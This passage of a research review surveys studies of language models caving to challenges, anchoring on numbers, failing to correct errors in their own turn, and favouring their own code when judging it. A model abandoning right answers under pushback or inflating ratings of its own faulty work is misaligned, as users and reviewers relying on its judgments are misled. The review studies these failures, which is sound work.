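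Kumaran and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They used the condition with a hidden answer and no advice as a baseline for chance and for small effects of the prompt's wording. They also measured confidence from the model's probabilities, which do not depend on which letter it happens to pick in the second turn. Gemma 3 12B's average confidence was almost exactly right in the baseline condition but 21 points too high when the answer was visible. Chance also cannot easily explain why the gap disappeared when the model was told that the visible answer came from another model.

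The wording is harder to rule out. A prompt stating that "xx" has replaced the model's answer is unusual, and models can react to small changes in wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested two models on medical prompts altered by, for example, swapping a gender or using more colorful language. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the change had a larger effect than repeated sampling from the same prompt, but in 12 of those 14, the effect was not distinguishable from that of an ordinary paraphrase. Testing several paraphrases of the "visible" and "hidden" prompts would improve Kumaran's design.

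Starting afresh can also help. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small programming models up to eight more attempts at tasks they had failed. Some retries used only the original prompt, while others also included the failed program and a notice that it was wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter model eventually solved 74.9% of all tasks when it started afresh and 68.8% when it saw its failed program. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 77.8% and 70.9%, respectively. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference was too small to be significant.

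When the models were given a failed program, 33% to 68% of their retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. The models had been told that their answer was wrong, so overconfidence probably doesn't explain the repetition. The failed program seems to have acted as an anchor for the next one. Verma found no such harm from adding solutions to other tasks. But he did not test another model's failed program for the same task, so the effect may depend little on whether the model wrote the program itself.

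### Challenges that contain no evidence

Most people who doubt a chatbot's answer ask whether it is sure, without saying how accurate they are themselves. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of such challenges in *Are You Sure?*. In their FlipFlop experiment, ten models answered classification questions from seven tasks, and each answer was then challenged in one of five ways. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by about 17 points. Random choice cannot explain the changes, because the models always gave their most probable reply.

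Wording made a large difference. "Are you sure?" led to changed answers in 27.3% of cases, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" did so in 57.3%. The second version adds disagreement but no reason for it. This fits Kumaran's finding that models react too strongly to an opposing opinion, even when that opinion is worthless.

All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 6.4 points because most of its first answers were right. Claude 1.3 changed 61.6% of its answers and lost 35.1 points of accuracy.

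Many later models are steadier. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, challenged nine reasoning models eight times whenever their first answer was right. The challenges came in random order and included a plain "Are you sure?", insults, appeals to expertise or majority opinion, and suggestions of a specific wrong answer. GPT-5.1 kept its right answer through all eight rounds on 94% of the questions, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on 95%. DeepSeek-R1 did so on 60% and Claude 4.5 on 48%, although Claude 4.5 had the highest accuracy on first answers of the nine, at 94.9%.

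Models that abandoned a right answer when challenged often returned to it later. Claude 4.5 did so after at least two rounds of wrong answers on 173 of its 664 questions, and switched back and forth repeatedly on another 94. Suggesting a particular wrong answer was one of the two most effective challenges for every model, while claiming to be an expert was generally the least effective.

Li and colleagues challenged only right answers, so a model that never changed its answer would have achieved a perfect score. GPT-5.1's results were different in *DERELAB* (2026), which also requires models to change their answers, because new information arrives over several turns and sometimes overturns the earlier conclusion. GPT-5.1 kept its first prediction in 43% of the conversations where the correct answer had changed, and Qwen3-32B did so in 48%.

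A model can ignore irrelevant information and still revise its answer when relevant information arrives. Gemma-4-31B kept an outdated first prediction in at most 5% of such conversations and wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1% of irrelevant updates. GPT-5.1 ignored irrelevant information equally well, so its weakness was in accepting relevant information.

### Anchors from outside the model

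In Kumaran's experiment, an answer attributed to another model did not measurably bias the model toward it. Numbers in the prompt can still influence a model's estimates, as they do people's. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 100 questions chosen to be unfamiliar to them. For 60 of these, the model first judged whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, for example whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then gave its own estimate. For the other 40, an irrelevant statement containing a number came before the question, for example "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican.

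For the higher-or-lower questions, the researchers used a standard anchoring index:

|median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|.

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. Human results are usually between 0.4 and 0.6. The models ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama 3.2 1B, with GPT-4o at 0.34.

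Irrelevant numbers had less effect on the better models. Huang, Bie and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the number made a statistically significant difference and the average relative change in the answer was above 20%. By that standard, Llama 3.2 1B was anchored on 67.5% of the questions, GPT-4o on 12.8%, DeepSeek-R1 on 15% and Qwen3-235B in thinking mode on 5%. The relative change compares individual answers given with and without the number, so random variation between answers can raise it and may make the smallest models look more anchored than they are.

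The evidence that reasoning helps is modest. Across both question types, the two reasoning models were anchored 22% and 25% of the time, and GPT-4o 27.3%. These are different models, and the researchers did not compare one model with its reasoning on and off. Asking two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to think carefully slightly raised the share of anchored questions. An extra turn to refine the answer raised it from 34.7% to 38.4% for Llama and from 40% to 48% for Qwen. Having the model first set out a standard for its answer reduced the share to 24.7% for Llama but made no difference for Qwen.

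A model's existing knowledge seems to matter more. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) measured a median anchoring index of exactly 0 for GPT-OSS-120B on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less returned the anchor. This is not clearly a mistake when the anchor is the only information available. Human anchoring is most puzzling when people have partial knowledge, and the study did not test such questions.

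A model's confidence may affect how easily it is swayed, separately from whether it knows the right answer. According to the summary in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that models can resist an anchor when confidently wrong and can be swayed by one when right but unsure. The models in Kumaran's study also changed their answers less often the more confident they had been.

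### Remembering and judging a choice

A visible choice can also affect how a model describes the options. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of options, each with ten good or bad features, and then state which option each feature belonged to. Most models placed good features more accurately when they belonged to the chosen option, even though all the features were still in the context.

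Some of this was probably ordinary confusion, because GPT models also tended to assign bad features to the option they had chosen, which doesn't justify the choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with newer models, measured the difference in accuracy between good features of chosen and rejected options. The difference was 32 points for GPT-4o-mini, 12 for GPT-4o, 7 for Qwen3-235B and 6 for DeepSeek-R1.

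The first study also included a test that did not depend on recall. One model chose between two job candidates, and another model then interpreted neutral traits of both. GPT-4o scored the interpretations from −5 (unfavorable) to 5 (favorable). The average was 2.3 for the chosen candidate and −1.6 for the rejected one. When the prompt described the candidate as chosen "by you", the scores moved further apart, to 3.5 and −2.3. In a similar test, 284 people averaged 2.11 and −2.17.

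Telling a model that it had made the choice thus strengthened the bias, but the models favored the chosen candidate even without being told this. In Kumaran's result, by contrast, the effect disappeared when the answer came from another model. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone asked to interpret a neutral trait of a successful candidate may reasonably assume that the trait counted in the candidate's favor, whereas a city's latitude does not depend on who chose which answer.

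## The same error in the user's message and in the model's own

Kumaran's experiments compared visible answers with hidden ones. Another approach keeps a wrong answer visible but moves it from the model's turn to the user's message. This can help show whether a model that leaves a mistake uncorrected lacks the knowledge to correct it or has the knowledge but doesn't use it.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models in this way, all without long reasoning traces. In a simple example, the user asked for the answer to 1 + 1. In one version, a prefill began the model's turn with "The answer is 3", and the model, continuing from there, ended its turn without comment. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replied that the answer was 2 and explained why.

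If a model corrects a mistake in the user's message but leaves the same mistake in its own turn, the reason cannot be ignorance, because it has shown that it knows enough to correct it. This is why Tsui used injected errors. When a model makes a mistake by itself, it may not have known the answer, and its failure to correct the mistake would then tell us little.

The benchmark has three sets of questions. SCLI5, short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5", has 286 trivial questions with answers that are off by one or reversed, such as C for the letter after A. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 grade-school math problems. For each, GPT-4.1 put a mistake, such as a misread quantity or a miscalculation, into one step of a worked solution and carried it through to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions to harder math problems, with real mistakes made by a language model other than the one under test.

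### The self-correction blind spot

For each set, Tsui measured how often a model reached the right final answer despite the mistake, and calculated the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Llama 3.1 8B originally reached the right answer on GSM8K-SC 1.9% of the time after an error in its own turn and 65.2% of the time after the same error in the user's message. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 0.971. A value of 0 means there is no gap, and a negative value means the model does better with errors in its own turn. After Tsui retrained the model to reduce the gap, its accuracy was 36.3% and 55.6%. That gives a blind spot of 0.347, which means the model still missed about a third of the corrections it could have made.

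The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 models. The table gives their average accuracy in percent, and the last column gives it for when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

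Models varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B corrected 0.4%. The gap also appeared outside math. On faulty solutions to logic puzzles and object-tracking problems from Tyen's collection, four of the models had an average blind spot of 62.8%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models that accepted prefills, had a blind spot of 41.4%. It corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own turn.

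The two versions differ in more than who made the error. A user's wrong answer seems to invite a response. After the model itself writes "The answer is 3", the task looks finished and nobody has asked for a check, so the most likely continuation may be the end of the turn. Tsui acknowledges that the speaker and the position in the conversation always change together in this design, and therefore claims an effect of conversational role rather than authorship.

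### Training data, "Wait" and steering

Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning, the further training on example replies that helps turn a language model into a chatbot. People who write or rate these examples tend to prefer polished answers, so the model rarely sees a reply that contains a mistake and then corrects it. Tsui counted words and phrases that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in eight training datasets. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained none, and at least 95% of examples contained no more than one. In two datasets of traces from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

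The raw counts exaggerate this contrast, because long traces contain more words of every kind, and "however" often doesn't introduce a correction. But the explanation fits the results for reasoning models, which had a small or negative blind spot. After an error in its own turn, Qwen3-14B's average accuracy was 84.3% with a long trace and 11.7% without one. The model has the same stored knowledge in both modes, so something else must account for most of the difference.

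Tsui tested the explanation with three interventions. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, without any training. Text that rechecks the previous step is much more likely to follow "Wait" than a full stop. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on the two math sets. "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost the same as the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model.

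Every question in the benchmark contains an error, so these results do not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. This could happen often, as it did when Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to look for problems in its answers.

For the second intervention, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces that included corrections. Its blind spot fell by 76.0% on average. More than 98% of the traces were not about math, yet the model corrected far more errors in math problems than before. This suggests it learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new math.

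On two of the three sets, part of the reduction came from the retrained model becoming worse at correcting errors in the user's message, which lowers the blind spot because the formula is a ratio. On GSM8K-SC, its accuracy on these errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. If it had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have been 0.44 instead of 0.35. But most of the improvement was real, since accuracy after errors in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

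The third intervention changed the model's internal state instead of its text or training. As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's message. The average difference between them,

d = (1/N) Σ (h_model − h_user),

is a direction that encodes whose turn it is. Here h_model and h_user are the activations for one error in its two positions, and N is the number of errors. Subtracting a multiple of d while the model processes an error in its own turn makes its internal state more like the state it would have if the user had made the error. Researchers call this technique steering.

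Subtracting three times d raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, and subtracting five times d raised it to 31.4%. Adding d instead reduced accuracy to almost zero, while steering in a random direction by the same amount made little difference. Subtracting five times d raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 19.0% to 60.8%. Although d was calculated from GSM8K-SC alone, subtracting it also helped on the other sets, except where Qwen's gap was already small.

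Steering did not completely close the gap to the 65.2% and 89.5% that the two models reached when the error was in the user's message. Too much steering could also do harm. On the trivial questions, Llama's accuracy rose to 48.6% at the lower strength but was only 27.3% at the higher one. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along d, so it must help in some other way. At least two separate factors therefore seem to affect whether these models correct an error they are able to correct.

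### Errors that models made themselves

Injected errors may be much easier for a model to notice than those it makes itself. To check this, Tsui took wrong answers that three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had written and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own mistakes in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the questions. Leaving out the hardest competition problems raised the figures for one source to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

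The main limit on the result is that the 64.5% average applies to injected errors, and does not estimate how often models fail to correct everyday mistakes that they could correct. Tsui treats 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The remaining errors are ambiguous, because a model may leave a mistake in a user's message uncorrected for reasons other than ignorance. Some of the successes may also be lucky second attempts at the problem, which don't show that the model's role in the conversation mattered.

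The low figures agree with Tyen's finding that models had trouble locating mistakes even in another model's reasoning. But these figures come only from small models. A larger model might recognize more of its own mistakes when someone else presents them, or it might make mostly mistakes that are hard to recognize no matter who presents them.

### Naming an error and getting the answer right

In Tsui's main experiment, nobody asked the model to check anything. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, asked the model in every condition to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's working and kept only the problems on which the model at first continued without correcting it. They then either left the claim only there or also repeated it elsewhere, such as in a user's message, a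 calculator's output or a block labeled as memory.

The main measure was how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, repeating the claim outside the model's working significantly raised this rate, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B identified none of 30 false claims in its own working on math problems, but 26 of the 30 when they also appeared as memory.

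Repeating the claim does not by itself explain the increase. Qwen2.5 72B identified 16.7% of the false claims in its working, 23.3% when the researchers repeated them in the working, and 70.0% when they repeated them as memory. The label mattered a good deal. When the researchers replaced the word "memory" with a meaningless string, the rate was 30.0%, about the same as when they just put brackets around the claim. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can check such claims but have not learned to treat part of their own working as something separate that they can reject.

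The effect on final answers was much smaller. Even when the false claim appeared only in their own working, Qwen reached the right answer on 76.7% of the math problems and Llama on 70.0%. They evidently worked out the correct value without mentioning the mistake. Repeating the claim elsewhere did not significantly change either model's accuracy. Llama's fell to 56.7% with the memory label, but with only 30 problems this could be chance.

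A model that does not mention an error may therefore have avoided it anyway. Tsui's results are less open to this objection because they count right answers, but they may overstate how often models stay wrong when someone asks for a check. Llama 3.3 70B overcame only 27.5% of the errors in its own turn on GSM8K-SC. The two Llama figures are not strictly comparable, since the problems and errors differed, and Chen's models probably also had their original working in the context.

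Reasoning models again had less trouble, though not always. In a small test, DeepSeek-R1 identified every false claim in its working. Qwen3-30B, with its reasoning mode on, identified 53.3% of them, and 83.3% when the claims also appeared as memory.

### Rating code after writing it

Developers often ask a coding model to judge its own work, for example before they accept a patch (a proposed change to the code). Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* using SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with automated tests that determine whether a patch works. They chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that there would be plenty of faulty patches.

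Models wrote patches and rated their correctness on a ten-point scale. In the baseline condition, the patch appeared in a user's message in a fresh context. In the other two conditions, the model rated the same patch either in the turn in which it wrote it or in its next turn.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC was 0.99 in the fresh context, 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same turn and 0.92 when it did so in the next turn.

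AUROC fell because the model raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones. Adding one point to every rating would have kept the patches in the same order and left AUROC unchanged. The baseline of 0.99 is very high for judging code without running it, so the failing patches must have been fairly easy to recognize. The drop might be larger or smaller for subtler faults.

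The format of the request does not explain the drop either, because AUROC was still 0.99 when the researchers placed another model's patches in the judge's own turn. Across pairs of models, ratings rose most when the same model had written and rated the patch. Tsui's prefilled errors are more like the other model's patches, since the tested models had not written them. A model may be able to tell which text it would have been likely to write, or the misunderstanding that led to a faulty patch may also make the patch look right when the problem is still framed the same way.

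Telling the model explicitly who wrote the code had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues placed code in a user's message and told the model that it had written the code, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten. The researchers also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce its bias. Both tests used ratings of how risky the code was, so the results may not carry over exactly to judgments of whether code works.

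The effect of stated authorship is close in size to the one in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, although the two findings seem to conflict. In that study, the words "your own selection" raised the average score by about 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or 7% of the scale's range, and half a point out of ten is 5%. Khullar and colleagues may have considered the effect small mainly because placing the code in the model's own turn had a much larger effect. Judgments of story ideas, which the labeling study used, may also be easier to sway than judgments of code.

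On multiple-choice questions, the models rated every option, chose one, and then rated all the options again. Drawing attention to an option might by itself raise its rating, so the researchers checked whether the chosen option's rating rose more than the others did. It did, but the effect was weaker and less consistent across models than the effect on code. The questions included 1,000 with no right answer, where knowledge could not justify a higher rating. The result resembles the extra confidence that Kumaran's models had in visible answers, although here the models gave explicit ratings.

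### Do models prefer their own text?

Moving a model's work to a fresh context removes the sign that the model wrote it, but the model might still favor the work because of its style or content. Researchers call this self-preference. Many studies have reported it, but later studies attribute much of the apparent effect to other causes.

A good model may rate its own work highly because the work is good. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models each selected 20 story ideas from the same list of 200, so that writing style could not identify them. They then rated the selections without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points out of 7, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The average gap was only 0.003 points after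 the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

Difficulty can also look like self-preference. A model that has answered a question wrongly may be unable to judge other answers to it. If it picks its own wrong answer over a right one, it may just be guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Self-preference is then

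(preference for its own wrong answer) − (preference for another model's wrong answer),

with the same competing answer in both cases. On a reading test, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30.0% of being the better one. That looks like bias, but it gave other models' wrong answers about 36.5%.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. On a set of open-ended requests, however, Gemma 2 9B still favored its own inferior answers by 22.9 points. Among Qwen2.5 models on the same set, the remaining preference was close to zero for the smallest model and 11.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. Some real self-preference may therefore exist, and stronger models do not necessarily have less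 of it.

A reanalysis from October 2026 found no clear preference of this kind. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. Each of the five had also written a set of descriptions, so Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, could test whether models especially favored their own. The analysis treats the share of choices that went to the model-written text as

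yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ,

where i is the model that wrote the text and j the one that chose. Here μ is the overall average, aᵢ is the general appeal of i's writing, bⱼ is j's general liking for model-written text, and eᵢⱼ is what remains unexplained. The term γ, the own-model premium, applies only when the two models are the same.

Over 21,828 choices, the premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To test whether this could be due to chance, Żatuchin recalculated the premium under all 120 ways of matching choosers to writers, and it was at least that large in 17 of them. The study would probably have detected a premium of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3.

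All five models did favor model-written text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. The result concerns older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, and short descriptions rather than reasoning. Żatuchin discloses a competing interest because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can check the calculation against public data.

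Żatuchin applied the same method to an experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using passages written by a model or found by search. The own-model premium there was 14.8 points. But a passage that a model writes about a question tends to support the answer the model would already give, so the premium may reflect that agreement rather than who wrote the passage.

In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers to questions about medical images without being told who had written the answers. On average, they favored their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong than when they were right. They may have done so without recognizing their own work, since a model that misreads an image once is likely to misread it again when it checks the answer, and a fresh context would not prevent that.

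Models seem to have less trouble accepting a specific correction. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, used drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as writing only in capital letters. A program confirmed that a proposed edit fixed the problem without breaking any other instruction. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model made the same choice in a new conversation.

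Across 85 drafts from four mid-sized models, the model that wrote the draft rejected 15.3% of the valid edits, while the other models rejected 20.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, from −12.9 to 2.7 points, includes zero. The comparison is rough because the other models varied widely in strictness. The stated reasons also gave little sign of attachment to the draft. The writer objected to a fault in the edit in 38 of 39 rejections and simply preferred the original in the other one.

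A model may overrate its own faulty work and still accept a good correction to it, so this does not contradict the results on code. Khullar's models had to find the faults in their patches themselves, whereas Guey and Bougault's models only had to judge an edit that someone else had proposed.

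## Wrong reasoning planted at the start of a trace

A model can still detect a mistake in the middle of its reasoning before it answers. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) planted such mistakes to test whether a 175-billion-parameter assistant model used its written reasoning at all. The model wrote about four sentences of reasoning for each multiple-choice question. Another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the researchers deleted everything after that sentence. The first model then continued the reasoning from there and answered.

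One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its working, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67%, although the correct answer was also an option and was slightly closer to 6%.

Averaged over the positions of the planted mistake, the final answer changed in roughly 7% of cases on ARC Easy (grade-school science questions) and 52% on AQuA (algebra problems). The model got 96% of the ARC Easy questions right with or without written reasoning, so it hardly needed the reasoning. On AQuA, reasoning raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%. But on a set of logic questions, reasoning added only one percentage point, and planted mistakes still changed about 31% of the answers. Some of these changes may be due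 to chance, because the model wrote new reasoning after the mistake each time.

Lanham and colleagues counted it as a good sign when a mistake planted in a model's reasoning changed its answer. They wanted to know whether people can rely on written reasoning to learn how a model reached its answer, and a model that ignores a mistake in its reasoning has probably reached the answer some other way. Later studies treat the changed answer as a failure to recover from the mistake. A model that overrides its faulty reasoning gets more answers right, but its written reasoning is then a less reliable guide to how it reached them.

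### Four kinds of unhelpful reasoning

Reasoning models often recheck their work as they write a trace. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of this rechecking. They prepared four kinds of unhelpful passage. The table gives examples for the problem of finding p(8), where p is a polynomial of degree 5 and p(n) = n/(n² − 1) for n = 2 to 7. The answer is 3/56.

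| Kind | Where the passage came from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Filler phrases that the researchers combined by hand | Announces an answer without mentioning a polynomial |
| Irrelevant | A model's reasoning about a different question | Works out what plants make by photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | A model's reasoning about a slightly altered question | Finds p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3 |
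| Incorrect | A failed attempt by a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Concludes that p(8) = 1/9 |

The main tests used five R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the traces of its much larger R1 model. The tests covered 2,064 math, science and programming questions, 1,240 of which had an incorrect passage.

In the recognition test, a model saw a question and a passage and judged whether the passage was helpful. Most models did well on uninformative and irrelevant passages and somewhat less well on misdirecting ones, and larger models did better. All the models had great difficulty with incorrect passages. They were worse at judging these than at solving the same questions from scratch, and much better at approving correct reasoning than at rejecting incorrect reasoning.

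Further evidence suggests that these models are uneven at finding mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave newer models the puzzle solutions that Tyen and colleagues had collected. Depending on the puzzle, the 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill model found the first mistake in 25% to 87% of cases, and OpenAI's o3 found it in 64% to 92%.

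To test recovery, Yang and colleagues prefilled the start of the model's trace with the passage and left the trace open so that the model could change direction. Without a prefill, every model averaged above 70% accuracy. All four kinds of passage lowered accuracy, and irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting passages lowered it most. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy, which would be a drop from 75% to 6%, for example.

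The models could therefore recognize an irrelevant passage almost perfectly when asked about it, and still follow it in their own trace. The recognition test was easier, however, because the researchers asked whether the passage had solved the given question or a different one, which told the model what to look for. In the recovery test, the model had to raise that question itself. Telling the models in advance that their earlier thoughts might contain mistakes did not help, with accuracy changing by between −5 and 2 points.

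Larger models were worse at recovering from short irrelevant passages. When the prefill was the first 10% of an irrelevant passage, the smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep. The pattern was weaker for longer passages and absent for complete ones, where all sizes did about equally badly.

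They also read 30 failures and 30 successes of the 70-billion-parameter model with these short passages. In 28 of the failures, the model continued with the irrelevant topic. It rechecked its work at least once in 29 of the 30 failures, but only steps within that topic. In 16 of the successes, it detected that it was working on the wrong question. In another nine, it solved the right question only after the trace had ended, and the remaining five were lucky guesses.

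Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full misdirecting passages, but only by 2 to 13 points for the others. One possible reason is that a recheck usually starts with the preceding lines. If those lines are about the right problem or a similar one, the recheck may find the mistake, but if they are about photosynthesis, the model is likely to check the biology instead of returning to the problem. Even where the phrase helped most, the models reached no more than about half their normal accuracy.

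### Bad beginnings that a model wrote itself

Most of Yang's passages were unlike anything the model would have written itself. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a test that used beginnings from the model's own attempts. For each model, the researchers chose ten competition math problems that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They kept the first 15% of one failed attempt at each problem and had the model complete it 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the model started from scratch. The paper calls this the "prefix dominance trap".

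Some drop is unavoidable in this design. Let p be the chance of a right answer from a given beginning, and μ the average of p over all the beginnings a model writes. Beginnings taken from failed attempts then have an average chance of

μ − Var(p)/(1 − μ),

which is below μ whenever some beginnings are better than others. Suppose half of a model's beginnings lead to a right answer 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 60%. Seven out of eight failures then come from the worse half, so beginnings taken from failures succeed only 37.5% of the time.

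A drop of 20 points therefore means that the first 15% of a trace already has a large influence on the outcome. These beginnings do not necessarily contain a mistake that the model overlooked, since the model may just have chosen a laborious method. Even when continuing from the beginnings of successful attempts, the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model reached the right answer only 74.4% of the time.

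The paper's remedy is to let parallel runs of the same model share their progress. At regular intervals, each run writes a summary of at most 256 tokens and reads summaries from a few of the others. This leaves both the bad beginning and the model unchanged, unlike restarting before the mistake or training the model on failed beginnings. It cut the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy loss from 19.88 to 7.81 points. When all 16 runs started from bad beginnings, this time 30% of a trace long, accuracy still rose from 28.75% to 41.88%.

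In one problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, the bad beginning was an attempt to find the upper limit of a squared diagonal, although the problem required the lower limit. A run that continued alone answered 80, while a run that read the other runs' summaries took the correct answer, 480, from one of them after some checking.

Sharing worked best early on. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, changed course after 18% of exchanges at 8,000 tokens but only 6% at 24,000. The practical benefit is smaller than the gains for single runs suggest, because anyone who runs a model many times in parallel can take a majority vote. On the full set of 30 problems, sharing raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 64.5% to 77.3%, but its majority-vote accuracy rose only from 80% to 83.3%, a gain of one problem.

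### Small changes to a model's own working

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted smaller errors. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and Llama 3.1 405B then altered a detail, such as by changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The original model then continued from the altered opening. In another version, all the models continued from the same altered openings, which a different model had written. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved.

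| Model | No error | Error in another model's opening | Error in its own opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 16.3 | 12.1 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 24.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 46.4 | 43.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 39.0 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 87.0 | 89.3 |

Silver and colleagues emphasize that even ordinary models sometimes recovered without being asked to check anything. Llama 3.3 70B recovered more often than in Tsui's experiment, perhaps because the errors here affected only the opening, which left more room for a correction.

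Who had written the rest of the opening made little difference for the five ordinary models but a large difference for QwQ, an early reasoning model. Silver and colleagues read QwQ's solutions and found that it tended to start checking itself only when the opening was in a familiar style. The planted text's style, as well as its error, may therefore have done harm.

Von Recum's main experiment supports this. It tested nine reasoning models, only on problems that all nine had solved. The researchers cut each model's correct trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, altered it, and had the model continue eight times. They counted a problem as solved if at least five of the eight answers were right. The alterations included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia.

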